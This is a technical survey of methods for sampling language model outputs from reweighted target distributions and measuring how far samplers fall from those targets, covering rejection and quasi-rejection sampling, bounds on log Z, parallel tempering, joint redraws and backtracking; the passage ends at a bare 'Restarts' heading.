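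The table of transition probabilities K(x, y) can then be used to compute the distance as well as to check detailed balance. Multiplying the starting distribution by this table t times gives the exact distribution after t steps, so the total variation distance has no sampling error. If the sampler is too complicated for that, you can run it many times and count how often each text comes up, but the counts are noisy. With 10,000 draws over 1,000 equally likely texts, even a perfect sampler would appear to be about 0.125 away from the target. It is therefore fairer to compare the sampler's measured distance with the distance measured from 10,000 exact draws from the listed target.

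The permitted tokens should be chosen so that the test is hard in the same ways as the real problem. At least one early token should determine what can follow, and the texts should differ in length and probability. A symmetric test can miss a fault in a sampler, as it did with Structured Voronoi Sampling.

A sampler that passes on short texts may still fail on long ones. If it chooses a cut point uniformly and redraws the tokens from there on, it redraws the first token much less often in a 500-token text than in a three-token one. Small errors also add up over a long text. For example, a sampler might converge to a slightly wrong distribution, with a KL divergence from the target of 0.01 at each token, independently of the others. Over three tokens, the total KL divergence is 0.03, so the total variation distance is at most 0.12 by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds it by √(KL/2). Over 500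 tokens, the total KL divergence is 5 and the total variation distance is around 0.9.

### Exact samples from rejection

For long texts, a set of exact draws from the target distribution can replace the full list. Rejection sampling can supply these draws when texts that satisfy a hard constraint are not too rare, but it is impractical for most power distributions. Accepting base-model texts with probability p(x)^(α−1) would give exact draws, but at α = 4 a text with base probability e⁻⁵⁰ would be accepted once in e¹⁵⁰ tries.

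In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) used this method on a large scale, drawing 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They then searched the responses for features such as a swear word or a Chinese character. The responses with a given feature are exact draws from the model's distribution conditional on that feature, and their share of the total estimates Z. Z ranges from about 10⁻⁵ to 0.1 across the 21 test tasks. Each task has at least roughly 500 matching responses, so the standard error of log Z is below 0.05.

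Two averages measure how far a sampler's output distribution q is from the target π. The average of log(π(x)/q(x)) over 250 exact draws from π estimates KL(π‖q), and the average of log(q(x)/π(x)) over up to 128 of the sampler's own valid texts estimates KL(q‖π). Each exact draw's contribution is capped at 50, because a single text that the sampler cannot produce would otherwise make the first average infinite.

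On one task, the model had to use a swear word while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged". Fine-tuning a copy of the model on exact draws took 3.7 million model calls and gave divergences of 3.1 and 4.3. For the best prompt that an automatic search found, both were about 25. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tried both uses little compute and comes close to the target. Even 3.1 is large, since Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit on total variation distance once the divergence exceeds 2. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes how total variation distance soon saturates when distributions differ a lot, while KL divergence has no upper limit and reacts strongly to rare texts.

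Xun and colleagues included a control that only repeated stored exact draws, chosen at random. Its KL(π‖q) was 50, the worst possible, because none of the 250 reference texts was in its store. Their 21 tasks limited responses to 50 tokens. When they allowed 2,048 tokens on two further tasks, every method did worse, partly because KL divergence accumulates with length.

This scoring requires q(x) for any given text, which a Markov chain sampler cannot supply. Someone with a chain can still compare its final texts with exact draws. The difference in any event's frequency between the two sources is a lower bound on the total variation distance, apart from sampling error. With 250 texts from each source, the standard error of that difference is up to 0.045. A good way to look for an event with a large difference is to train a classifier to tell the sources apart and test it on unseen texts. If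 it labels 70 per cent of each source correctly, the estimated lower bound is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it does no better than guessing, a stronger classifier might still succeed.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

Ordinary rejection sampling needs a number β at least as large as s(x)/q(x) for every text, where s is the target's score and q the proposal. Often nobody knows such a number, or it is so large that almost every draw fails. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, dropped the requirement. Their quasi-rejection sampler works with any positive β:

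1. Draw a text x from q.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, s(x)/(βq(x))). Otherwise return to step 1.

The probability of drawing and accepting x is min(s(x), βq(x))/β. The output distribution is therefore π_β(x) = min(s(x), βq(x))/Z_β, where Z_β is the sum of the numerators over all texts, and the acceptance rate is Z_β/β. A larger β brings the output closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate.

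Let A_β be the set of texts for which s(x)/q(x) is at most β. On this set the numerator is just s(x). Since Z_β cannot exceed Z, π_β(x) is at least π(x) there, so π can exceed π_β only outside A_β. The total variation distance is the sum of π(x) − π_β(x) over the texts where that difference is positive. It follows that

total variation distance ≤ 1 − π(A_β).

The bound can be loose. In the toy model, suppose the target is the power distribution with α = 2 and the base model makes the proposals, so that s(x)/q(x) = p(x). With β = 0.4, the sampler is exact and accepts 49 per cent of draws. With β = 0.2, it accepts 58 per cent, but B's share falls from 0.82 to 0.69. The true distance is then 0.13, but the bound is 0.82 because B's text lies outside A_β.

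Importance weights give a sharper estimate. Draw N texts from q, compute w = s(x)/q(x) for each, and write w_β for the smaller of w and β. The average of w estimates Z, and the average of w_β estimates Z_β. The distances are then approximately

- total variation: half the average of |w/Z − w_β/Z_β|
- KL(π‖π_β): log(Z_β/Z) plus the average of (w/Z) · log(w/w_β)

The same batch of draws can be used for every β, so a user can plot distance against acceptance rate before choosing β. Dividing by an estimated Z makes the estimators biased, though Eikema and colleagues call them unbiased. This bias vanishes only as N grows.

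The first test of the method used numbers, with a Poisson distribution of mean 11 as the target and one of mean 10 as the proposal. The ratio of the two probabilities at x is e⁻¹ · 1.1ˣ, which grows without limit, so ordinary rejection sampling is impossible. With β = 4, however, A_β contains every number up to 25, and a draw from the target exceeds 25 with probability about 0.00008. The sampler accepts a quarter of its draws, and its estimated distance from the target in the experiment was below 0.0001.

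A text experiment started from GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The target distribution reweighted this model so that every subject was a scientist and half were women, and otherwise changed it as little as possible. The proposals came from a model trained to approximate the target. Eikema and colleagues compared their sampler with local Metropolis–Hastings, which inserts, deletes or replaces one token at a time, and independent Metropolis–Hastings, which draws each candidate independently from the proposal model. The table shows results for 1,000 texts per method. Each text kept took about 1,000 draws or steps.

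| Method | Women (target 50%) | Scientists (target 100%) | Different texts | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal model alone | 28.1% | 69.2% | 100% | – |
| Local, one long chain | 0% | 100% | 0.1% | unknown |
| Local, restarted for each text | 26.6% | 68.2% | 100% | unknown |
| Independent, one long chain | 51.5% | 99.9% | 94.9% | unknown |
| Independent, restarted for each text | 48.8% | 99.8% | 100% | unknown |
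| Quasi-rejection | 49.3% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.02 |

The long local chain was at the same text in all 1,000 recorded samples. The restarted local chains began from the proposal model's texts and after 1,000 steps still had much the same shares of women and scientists. Each local result comes from a single run, which the researchers acknowledge might have had an unlucky start. Restarted independent chains did about as well as quasi-rejection, so the main advantage of quasi-rejection here is the estimate in the last column. At ten draws per text that estimate was 0.29, which shows that ten draws are too few.

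The more recent *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also uses approximate rejection sampling, but for a different purpose. Best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward is known to have a problem, which is that answers can get worse as the number of candidates grows. Huang, Block and colleagues built a rejection scheme that prevents this, and they judge it by the quality of the answers rather than the distance to a chosen target.

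### Why a chain's output has no computable probability

The estimates for quasi-rejection work because π_β(x) has a formula that needs only s(x), q(x) and one constant. For a Markov chain, the probability of being at x after t steps is

μ_t(x) = Σ_y μ_{t−1}(y) K(y, x),

a sum over every text y that the chain could have visited one step earlier. Each μ_{t−1}(y) is another such sum, so the full calculation covers every path from every starting text. Without μ_t(x), nobody can average log(μ_t(x)/π(x)), even with Z in hand.

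Coupled chains avoid the calculation. In *General coupling-based f-divergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Corenflos and Dau (2025) extend the approach from total variation distance to KL divergence in both directions, with upper bounds that hold asymptotically, and demonstrate it on classical statistical models.

Sequential Monte Carlo has the same problem, since its probability of returning a given text is a sum over all the populations that could have produced that text. But its estimate of Z compensates for much of this.

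### Bounding log Z from both sides

Zhao and colleagues show that log Z lies between two averages, and the gap between them gives an upper bound on the sampler's distance from the target. The derivation is short for importance sampling, which is sequential Monte Carlo without resampling.

Let Q be the distribution of K independent draws x₁, …, x_K from the proposal q. Let P be the distribution that results from replacing one of them, at a random position, with an exact draw from π. The ratio of the two is

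P/Q = (1/K) · Σᵢ π(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) = Ẑ/Z,

because π(x) = s(x)/Z and Ẑ is the average of the weights s(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ). Taking logarithms gives log Ẑ = log Z + log(P/Q), and therefore

- the average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs is log Z − KL(Q‖P)
- the average of log Ẑ over runs that contain an exact draw is log Z + KL(P‖Q)

A KL divergence is never negative, so these averages are a lower and an upper bound on log Z. The gap between them is the sum of the two divergences.

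P and Q describe whole batches, but the same limit applies to the text that the sampler returns. The sampler picks this text from the batch with probability proportional to its weight. Given a batch from P, the exact draw is at position i with probability proportional to wᵢ, so picking by weight returns an exact draw from π. Picking by weight from a batch drawn from Q returns the sampler's ordinary output. Applying the same random choice to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so each divergence between the output and the target is at most the corresponding divergence between batches.

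With resampling, Q also includes the resampling choices. To draw from P, the program enters the exact text as one of the K particles and keeps at least one copy of its opening through every resampling.

For the toy constraint problem with two particles, the lower and upper bounds on log Z are −1.12 and −0.52, and the true value is −0.78. The gap between the bounds is 0.59, and the distance from the target is 0.27.

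In practice, only the bounds are known, not the true values. Suppose the bounds are −12.3 and −11.9. The two divergences between output and target then add up to at most 0.4 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, each is at least 2d², where d is the total variation distance, so 4d² is at most 0.4 and d is at most about 0.32. This is still large, since the bound allows an event to have a probability of 0.5 under the target and 0.18 in the output.

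Both bounds are expectations, so they must be estimated from a finite number of runs. If 20 runs for each bound vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap has a standard error of about 0.09. Two standard errors above an estimated gap of 0.4 is 0.59, which would allow a distance as large as 0.38. Rare large values of Ẑ can make even this margin too small.

### What the exact draw adds

Exact draws fall in each mode with its probability under the target, even if the sampler rarely reaches that mode. In the earlier example with 64 particles and two equally probable modes, most ordinary runs miss the mode the sampler rarely reaches and give half of Z, so the lower estimate can look stable. An exact draw comes from that mode half the time and then makes Ẑ far too large. The true bounds lie 0.52 below and 0.82 above log Z, and this gap of 1.34 clearly signals a problem.

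Zhao and colleagues point out that one exact draw is enough to compute an upper estimate. That estimate is unreliable, though, because if the draw comes from the well-covered mode, Ẑ will probably be half of Z again and the estimated gap will be zero. Ten independent exact draws would all miss a mode with half the probability only once in a thousand times, but they would all miss a mode with 5 per cent of the probability 60 per cent of the time.

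An older method does not need exact draws. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes lower and upper estimators of log Z that use only texts from the base model. Their guarantee holds only once the number of draws exceeds a threshold that the theorem doesn't specify.

Exact draws from the target distribution are easy to generate for some problems. Suppose the task is to write 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation. If we generate 25 tokens from the base model and treat the last 10 as given, the first 15 are an exact draw from the target distribution for that continuation. This tests the sampler only on continuations the model generated, which may be easier than the ones a user would choose.

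### Toxic stories and one-star reviews

Once the bounds are tight enough to give log Z, we can measure the divergence in both directions between π and any model q that generates text token by token. KL(q‖π) is log Z plus the average of log(q(x)/s(x)) over draws from q, and KL(π‖q) is the average of log(s(x)/q(x)) over exact draws from π, minus log Z. For the proposal that enters the rare mode with probability 0.001, KL(q‖π) is 0.69 and KL(π‖q) is 2.76, because only KL(π‖q) gives much weight to that mode.

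Zhao and colleagues measured both divergences for several trained models. One task used TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and weighted each story by a classifier's probability that it was toxic. The other used GPT-2-medium, began each text with "I bought this", and weighted it by the probability that it was a one-star review. The table shows four of the six methods.

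| Method | Toxic stories: KL(q‖π) | Toxic stories: KL(π‖q) | Reviews: KL(q‖π) | Reviews: KL(π‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FUDGE (twists learned by classification) | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| DPG (fine-tuning to reduce KL(π‖q)) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| PPO (fine-tuning to reduce KL(q‖π)) | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest KL(q‖π), which its training reduces, but a higher KL(π‖q) than contrastive twists and DPG. The contrast was sharper when the task was to fill in 15 tokens before a given continuation. PPO had a lower KL(q‖π) than contrastive twists, 19.4 against 23.9, but a much higher KL(π‖q), 14.1 against 8.9, so the two divergences rank these methods in opposite orders. A high KL(π‖q) is consistent with a model that neglects part of the target, but it does not identify which part.

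These figures describe one text drawn directly from each model, without resampling. Even the lowest divergence in the table, 0.47, allows a total variation distance of up to 0.48.

In a separate test, the target included only stories that the classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find exact draws. Importance sampling from the base model generally found no qualifying story, so its lower bound was useless. Proposals based on learned twists produced tight bounds with far fewer particles than the base model needed.

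### What the weights cannot reveal

Importance weights carry information only about texts that the proposal has produced. As with particles, if every draw in a batch misses a mode, the miss cannot be detected from the weights, and any distance computed from them measures only the distance to the rest of the target.

The quasi-rejection estimates can mislead in a similar way. If β is set to the largest weight in the batch, every text in the batch belongs to A_β, and the estimated bound and both estimated distances are exactly zero. Choosing β on one batch and estimating the distances on another is safer, as is checking whether the largest weight keeps rising as the batches grow.

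When the proposal model is truncated, more sampling cannot close the gap to the target distribution. In a paraphrasing experiment, Eikema and colleagues restricted the proposal model to its 30 most likely tokens at each step. They estimated distances of 0.20, 0.42 and nearly 0 for three sentences, but these estimates leave out every acceptable paraphrase that needs a token outside those 30. The estimates also rest on very few texts, since a million draws at their acceptance rate of 10⁻⁵ yield about ten accepted texts.

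The estimated divergence also depends on the reference distribution. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026), which concerns models of materials, uses a reference computed on a grid and warns that regions the sampler never explores contribute nothing to the estimate. A chain stuck in one of two equal modes would still have a divergence of log 2 from such a reference, because it overrepresents the mode it visits. If the reference consists of the samplers' own texts, as in the grammar experiments of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, the estimate cannot reflect a mode that all the samplers miss. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* evaluates a bound on KL divergence using only the strings that its sampler drew, and states that the resulting values do not bound the error on the full distribution.

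Numerical noise can distort the weights as well. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* reports that changing how a server batches requests can shift a model's output distribution. The probabilities that a program computes may therefore differ from those that generated the text. A consistent error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which is more than the gap of 0.4 between the bounds of −12.3 and −11.9 in the example. Scoring the same texts several times under different batch sizes shows roughly how large the error is.

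Researchers sometimes use a weaker comparison than a distance between distributions. Golowich and colleagues considered using the gap in log Z, but compared average log-probabilities instead because they judged that, even in their simple setting, they had too few particles for the output distribution to be close to the target.

### When no algorithm can compute Z

Lin and McCarthy (2022), in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions in Energy-Based Sequence Models*, study families of models flexible enough to imitate any computer program, including an idealised transformer with unlimited numerical precision. They prove that no algorithm that always finishes can compute the normalising constant Z, also called the partition function, for every model in such a family. They also prove that, for any fixed factor, no randomised algorithm can estimate Z to within that factor with probability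 above 2/3 for every model.

The proof turns a computer program into a scoring function. Each string of n zeros and ones gets a score of 1/3ⁿ⁺¹. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so the scores across all lengths add up to 1. A string gets an extra score of k if it is a complete record of the program running until it stops. Checking one record is quick, so the score of any given string is easy to compute. But the total score Z is 1 + k if the program eventually stops and 1 if it runs forever, and no algorithm can decide for every program which value is correct.

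A further theorem concerns a single model whose Z is either 1 or 2, but the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot prove which. For this model, nobody can prove that any ordinary left-to-right proposal has the finite β that rejection sampling needs.

The theorems do not apply to most of the targets people sample from language models. Lin and McCarthy show that Z is computable if only finitely many texts have a positive score, which any limit on length ensures. Z is also computable if no text's score exceeds its probability under a left-to-right model that always stops eventually. Hard constraints and power distributions with α of at least 1 meet this condition. Reward-weighted targets meet it after division by a constant if the reward has a known maximum.

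The algorithm for the second case adds up scores text by text and keeps a running total of the base model's probabilities. When that total reaches 1 − ε, the remaining texts can add at most ε to Z. But if a typical text has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, covering half of the base model's probability takes about 10⁴³ texts.

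## Getting a stuck sampler to move between modes

A chain can stay in one mode for several reasons, and each calls for a different change to the sampler.

| Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Most cuts fall in routine passages, so the method of solution never changes | Cut where the model becomes uncertain |
| The sampler proposes texts from other modes but rejects them | Parallel tempering |
| Several words hold one another in place | Redraw those words together |
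| A left-to-right sampler commits to an opening that turns out badly | Backtracking |
| Every run stays where it started | Restarts, with a correction |

Each remedy needs two checks: that it leaves the target distribution unchanged, and that it makes the chain move between modes more often for the same amount of computation. An exact calculation on a small invented model can confirm the first. To measure the second, one can label each text by a feature that identifies its mode, such as the method of proof, and divide the number of steps that change the label by the number of tokens generated, including those in rejected proposals. A sampler that changes the label 10 times in 5 million tokens is no better than one that changes it 4 times in 2 million. Once there are dozens of changes, the chain effective sample size of the label per million tokens is a better measure, because repeated moves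 back and forth across the border between two modes inflate the count.

### Cutting where the model becomes uncertain

A sampler that rewrites a text from a uniformly chosen cut seldom revisits an early decision. Zhou and colleagues instead choose cuts by the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution,

h_t = −Σ p(w | x_{<t}) log p(w | x_{<t}),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens w and x_{<t} is the text before position t. Entropy is high when several tokens are plausible, and it often stays high for a while after a decision. They therefore use only the increases, Δ_t = max(0, h_t − h_{t−1}), and cut at position m with probability

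λ(m | x) = Δ_m^β / J(x),

where J(x) is the sum of Δ_t^β over all positions. Setting β = 0 gives uniform cuts. The experiments used β = 4, which makes a rise of 2 nats 16 times as likely to be chosen as a rise of 1 nat.

As with the perplexity-based cuts used for grammars, the value at the cut cancels in the acceptance probability but the totals do not. With u for the shared opening and v and v′ for the old and new endings,

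a(x, y) = min(1, [s(y) q(v | u) J(x)] / [s(x) q(v′ | u) J(y)]).

If the current text has rises of 2, 1 and 1 nats and the candidate has two rises of 2 nats, J is 18 for the current text and 32 for the candidate. The correction then multiplies the ratio by 18/32, or about 0.56. Without it, the sampler would favour texts where the model's uncertainty often jumps.

The rule never cuts where the entropy does not rise, so the sampler may be unable to reach some texts. The convergence argument therefore relies on adding a small constant to every Δ_m^β, and J must include this constant too.

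Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also choose cuts by entropy, but they omit the correction for cut probabilities and skip refinement of low-entropy blocks. They call the result an approximation and report that restoring the correction changes the log acceptance ratio little and in no consistent direction. When they compared the average log-likelihoods of their texts with those from a uniform-cut sampler, a statistical test found no difference for the version that rewrites only the current block, but the version that can rewrite earlier blocks shifted towards higher likelihoods. This is weak evidence that the sampler preserves its target distribution, because the version that showed no difference can never revise an earlier block, and the average log-likelihood can look right even when a whole mode is missing.

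To test whether entropy rises mark real decisions, Zhou and colleagues generated one solution to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points from the top tenth of entropy rises and five from the bottom tenth, then generated 16 new endings from each cut. The number of distinct final answers, divided by 16, averaged 0.63 after the large rises and 0.47 after the small ones. The wording of the endings also varied about a third more after the large rises. Zhou and colleagues did not match the two groups of cuts by position, and an earlier cut leaves more of the solution open, so position could explain part of the gap.

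They also asked another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to label cuts from actual runs without telling it which sampler had made them. In mathematics problems, it labelled 19.6 per cent of the entropy-based cuts as decision points, compared with 5.6 per cent of the uniform ones. In programming problems, the figures were 29.0 and 9.3 per cent. Both experiments examine where the sampler cuts and what it proposes there, but they do not count the accepted changes of method that move the chain between modes.

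The accompanying theorem compares mixing times on a tree of possible texts, where each text passes through k decisions and the model has no choice at the other tokens. It assumes that the tree is nearly symmetric:

- The target gives every complete text a probability within a factor e^η of uniform.
- The proposal gives every ending at least e^−η times its uniform probability.
- Entropy rises by the same amount at every decision and nowhere else.
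- The options at each decision lead to subtrees of the same shape.

Under these conditions the sampler cuts at the first decision with probability 1/k. The earlier bound (1 − λ/M)ⁿ then applies with λ = 1/k and M at most e^(2η), so the chain is within distance ε of the target after at most e^(2η) · k · log(1/ε) steps. For uniform cuts, the earlier lower bound grows with the text's length divided by the position of the first decision.

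Suppose a text of 3,072 tokens has 20 decisions, the first at token 10. With perfect symmetry (η = 0), entropy-based cuts reach a distance of 0.01 within 93 steps, while uniform cuts need at least 207. With η = 0.5, the bound for entropy-based cuts rises to about 250 steps, and the theorem no longer shows that they are faster. Real targets are far less symmetric. If two solutions have base log-probabilities 10 nats apart, their probabilities under the power distribution with α = 4 differ by a factor of e⁴⁰, so η is at least 20. The theorem explains why the number of decisions could matter more than the number of tokens, but it does not give a usable step count.

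### Parallel tempering

Better cuts do not help if the sampler rejects the texts they produce. Parallel tempering, which physicists introduced in the 1980s, runs several chains with targets of different sharpness and lets neighbouring chains swap their texts. A chain with a flatter target crosses between modes more easily, and swaps can pass the texts it finds to a chain with a sharper target. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to power distributions.

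Suppose the flatter chain has power α₁ and holds text x, and the sharper chain has power α₂ and holds text y. The joint target is π₁(x)π₂(y). A swap is its own reverse, so the proposal probabilities cancel and the Metropolis–Hastings ratio is

[π₁(y) π₂(x)] / [π₁(x) π₂(y)] = [p(y)^α₁ · p(x)^α₂] / [p(x)^α₁ · p(y)^α₂] = (p(x)/p(y))^(α₂ − α₁).

The normalising constants cancel, so the swap probability is

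min(1, exp[(α₂ − α₁)(log p(x) − log p(y))]).

If the flatter chain's text has a log-probability of −63 and the sharper chain's has −60, powers of 2 and 2.5 give a swap probability of e^−1.5, or 0.22. Powers of 2 and 4 give e^−6, or 0.0025. If the flatter chain has the more probable text, the swap always goes ahead.

In the toy model, one-token Gibbs sampling could never get from an A text to B's text. Suppose the stuck chain targets the power distribution with α = 2 and attempts swaps with a second chain at α = 1, which takes a fresh draw from the base model before each attempt. The stuck chain then crosses between A and B as often as the earlier Metropolis–Hastings chain that took its proposals from the base model, and B gets its correct share of 0.82.

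With long texts, a swap between powers 1 and 4 would almost never succeed, so the method needs a ladder of chains with powers in between. If log-probabilities are roughly normal with a standard deviation of σ nats, neighbouring powers must be about 1.8/σ apart for a swap rate of 0.2. With σ = 10 at every power, going from 1 to 4 would take about 17 gaps. Theodoropoulos and colleagues used a much shorter ladder for competition mathematics, with powers of 2.35, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9. The flattest chain, at 2.35, still has a sharp target and may be nearly as stuck as the others. They acknowledge that the method helps only if the flatter chains mix faster.

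Swaps leave each chain's own target unchanged, but they cannot repair a faulty update within a chain. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found such a fault in Karan and Du's published code. The code regenerates text only up to the current length, so once the chain accepts a shorter text, it can never return to a longer one. Theodoropoulos and colleagues give an example with at most two tokens, where the model chooses between "a" and the end token with equal probability. With α = 2, the target gives probability 2/3 to ending at once and 1/6 to each two-token text. When the faulty chain starts from a two-token text, its distance from the target falls to 0.29 after four steps and then climbs to 0.5. Half its final probability is on an unfinished "a", which the target excludes. The fix is to regenerate up to a fixed limit every time and fill the positions after the end token with padding that has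 probability 1.

The experiments included two controls with matched computation. One gave a single chain extra steps until it had generated at least as many tokens as the whole ladder. The other ran the same ladder without swaps and returned the sharpest chain's text. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | With swaps | One longer chain | Same ladder, no swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
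| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 88.0 | 85.6 | 84.9 |
| Harder mathematics (AIME) | 78.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 60.1 | 59.1 | 57.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 58.4 | 54.9 | – |

The ladder without swaps is the cleaner control because it differs only in the swaps, and the comparison with it suggests that swapping changed the output. Another comparison suggests that the runs had not converged. Theodoropoulos and colleagues tried two swap schedules. The first attempted every neighbouring pair in order each round, and the second alternated between odd and even pairs. Both schedules have the same target distribution, so after convergence their accuracy should differ only by chance, but the first was more accurate in all 15 comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

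### Swap rates and round trips

The swap rate is the share of attempted swaps that are accepted. Theodoropoulos and colleagues measured averages of 0.19 to 0.37 for two Qwen3 models and 0.35 to 0.58 for four others, and they cite roughly 0.15 to 0.6 as the recommended range. An average over the ladder can hide a neighbouring pair that rarely swaps, so each pair needs its own figure.

A round trip is a more demanding diagnostic. Tag the text in the flattest chain, let the tag follow it through swaps and rewrites, and count the rounds until it has reached the sharpest chain and come back. With two chains and a swap rate of a, each direction takes 1/a rounds on average, so a round trip takes 2/a. For K chains that attempt every pair in order each round, Theodoropoulos and colleagues derive an average of

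K · (1 + Σ (1 − a_k)/a_k)

rounds, where a_k is the swap rate of pair k and the rates are constant and independent of the past. Four chains with rates of 0.4 need 22 rounds. If the rates are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01, the average is still about 0.4, but a round trip takes 405 rounds.

For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the average swap rate was 0.199 with four chains. If all three adjacent pairs had that rate, a round trip would take about 52 rounds, and the upward half, from the flattest chain to the sharpest, about 25. Each run had 20 rounds, ten in each of two blocks, so many runs would have ended before any given text could make that climb. Theodoropoulos and colleagues do not report measured round trips.

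Frequent round trips don't guarantee movement between modes either. If all the chains are in the same mode, swaps succeed easily and texts travel up and down the ladder without changing mode. It therefore helps to count how often the sharpest chain receives a text with a new mode label. Dividing that count by the total number of tokens generated across all chains allows a fair comparison with a single chain.

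### Redrawing linked words together

Changing one word at a time fails when several words make one another likely, as in the BERT chain that could not leave "Papua New Guinea". A k-Gibbs sampler picks k of the n positions at random and redraws them jointly from the target's conditional distribution given the other words. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2024) analysed this sampler on a simple model of linked words, in which each position holds +1 or −1 and positions in the same cluster are very likely to agree. The target has two modes, one with the whole cluster at +1 and a less likely one with it at −1. Single changes can only move between them through very unlikely texts where the cluster disagrees, but a joint redraw can flip the whole cluster at once.

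The joint redraw works only if it includes every position in the cluster. If a 20-word text has three linked words, five random positions include all three with probability 0.009, and ten include them with probability 0.11. If the linked words are adjacent and have at least two other words on each side, a random run of five consecutive positions includes them with probability 0.19. Consecutive blocks are a better choice for set phrases.

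Li and colleagues compare k-Gibbs with a sampler that redraws every position at once but independently, each given the old values of the others. When most of the cluster is at −1, the independent sampler is likely to set each position to −1 again. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, k-Gibbs reaches the more likely mode in one step while the independent sampler fails to reach it in M steps. The conditions are demanding. For δ = 0.1 and M = 1,000, the cluster must have at least 93 positions, and in a text of 1,000 positions k must be 1,000. Redrawing all the positions jointly is an exact draw from the target, which the sampler was supposed to approximate. The theorem therefore shows a weakness of independent updates more than it provides a practical speed-up.

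A chain can also reach a mode quickly without mixing, because mixing requires it to visit every mode with about the right probability. Li and colleagues note that translation may need only one good sentence, while creative writing may need correctly weighted samples. In their one-step result with δ = 0.1, the likelier mode has at least 78 times the probability of the other, so a sampler that never visited the other would miss little more than 1 per cent of the target probability, compared with half if the two modes were equally likely.

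Redrawing three words jointly and exactly from a vocabulary of 30,000 would require 27 trillion scores. It is more practical to have a model fill the blanks one after another, multiply its probabilities to get the proposal probability q, and apply the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The probability of the reverse move must use the same blanks in the same order. Filling the blanks independently in a single pass could combine "San Diego" and "New York" into "San York".

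Each step also takes more computation as the block grows. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that redrawing k words at once improves the standard bound on mixing speed by a factor of at least k per step, which does not guarantee any gain per redrawn word. Any gain at equal computation has to come from moving linked words together when changing them one at a time leaves them stuck, so the label count should be divided by the number of model passes.

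### Backtracking through partial texts

Small errors in a twist function's estimates can make a left-to-right sampler commit to a bad opening. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely letters, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a constraint that forbids *c*. Suppose the twist function is 10 per cent too high after every *a* and exact otherwise. A sampler that uses it writes *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 1,000 letters, this adds about 24 *a*'s, and the total variation distance from the target is about 0.55.

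Their method, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. It walks on a tree whose nodes are partial texts, with the empty text at the root and complete texts at the ends of the branches. From a partial text z, the walk stays put half the time, which prevents it from being periodic. Otherwise it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights:

- deleting the last token, with weight ψ(z)
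- adding a token w, with weight p(w | z) · ψ(zw)

Here ψ is the twist function, which must equal the true factor φ for complete texts.

We can show that the target is correct by assigning the weight p(z)ψ(z) to the link between each partial text z and its parent. The walk then chooses among the links at its current node in proportion to their weights, and any such walk visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete text x has only one link, whose weight p(x)φ(x) is the text's score under the target. Complete texts therefore appear in the right proportions even if ψ is wrong everywhere else.

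In the toy constraint problem, suppose ψ is 1 after both A and B, so it does not distinguish between them. When the walk leaves A, it goes back to the root ten times out of eleven, because the one valid token has weight 0.1. In the long run, B's share of the complete texts is 0.4/0.46, or 0.87, which is correct. But if the program stops at the first complete text, B's share is only 0.79. The program should instead run for a preset number of steps and use the text only if it is complete at that point.

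Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors in ψ do not build up with text length for a broad class of errors, including errors that are small only on average. The basic case assumes texts of fixed length H and a ψ that is always within a factor c of the ideal twist. The walk has to cross the link above z to leave the texts that begin with z. At each later length, the links below z together weigh at most c² times as much as that link. The conductance is therefore at least 1/(4c²H), and by standard theory a walk from the empty text needs at most about c⁴H² steps, up to a logarithmic factor. The error factor does not multiply from token to token, although it can in left-to-right sampling.

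For 1,000 tokens and c = 1.1, that is on the order of a million steps. Golowich and colleagues point out that VGB's running time grows at least with the square of the length and that its steps must run sequentially. Sequential Monte Carlo can process its particles in parallel, in time proportional to the length. Their guarantee for it is also stronger than the one for VGB. Each step of VGB also needs the twist function's value for every possible next token, unless the program chooses the token by rejection sampling. A comparison at equal computation should count these evaluations as well as the generated tokens.

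### Restarts

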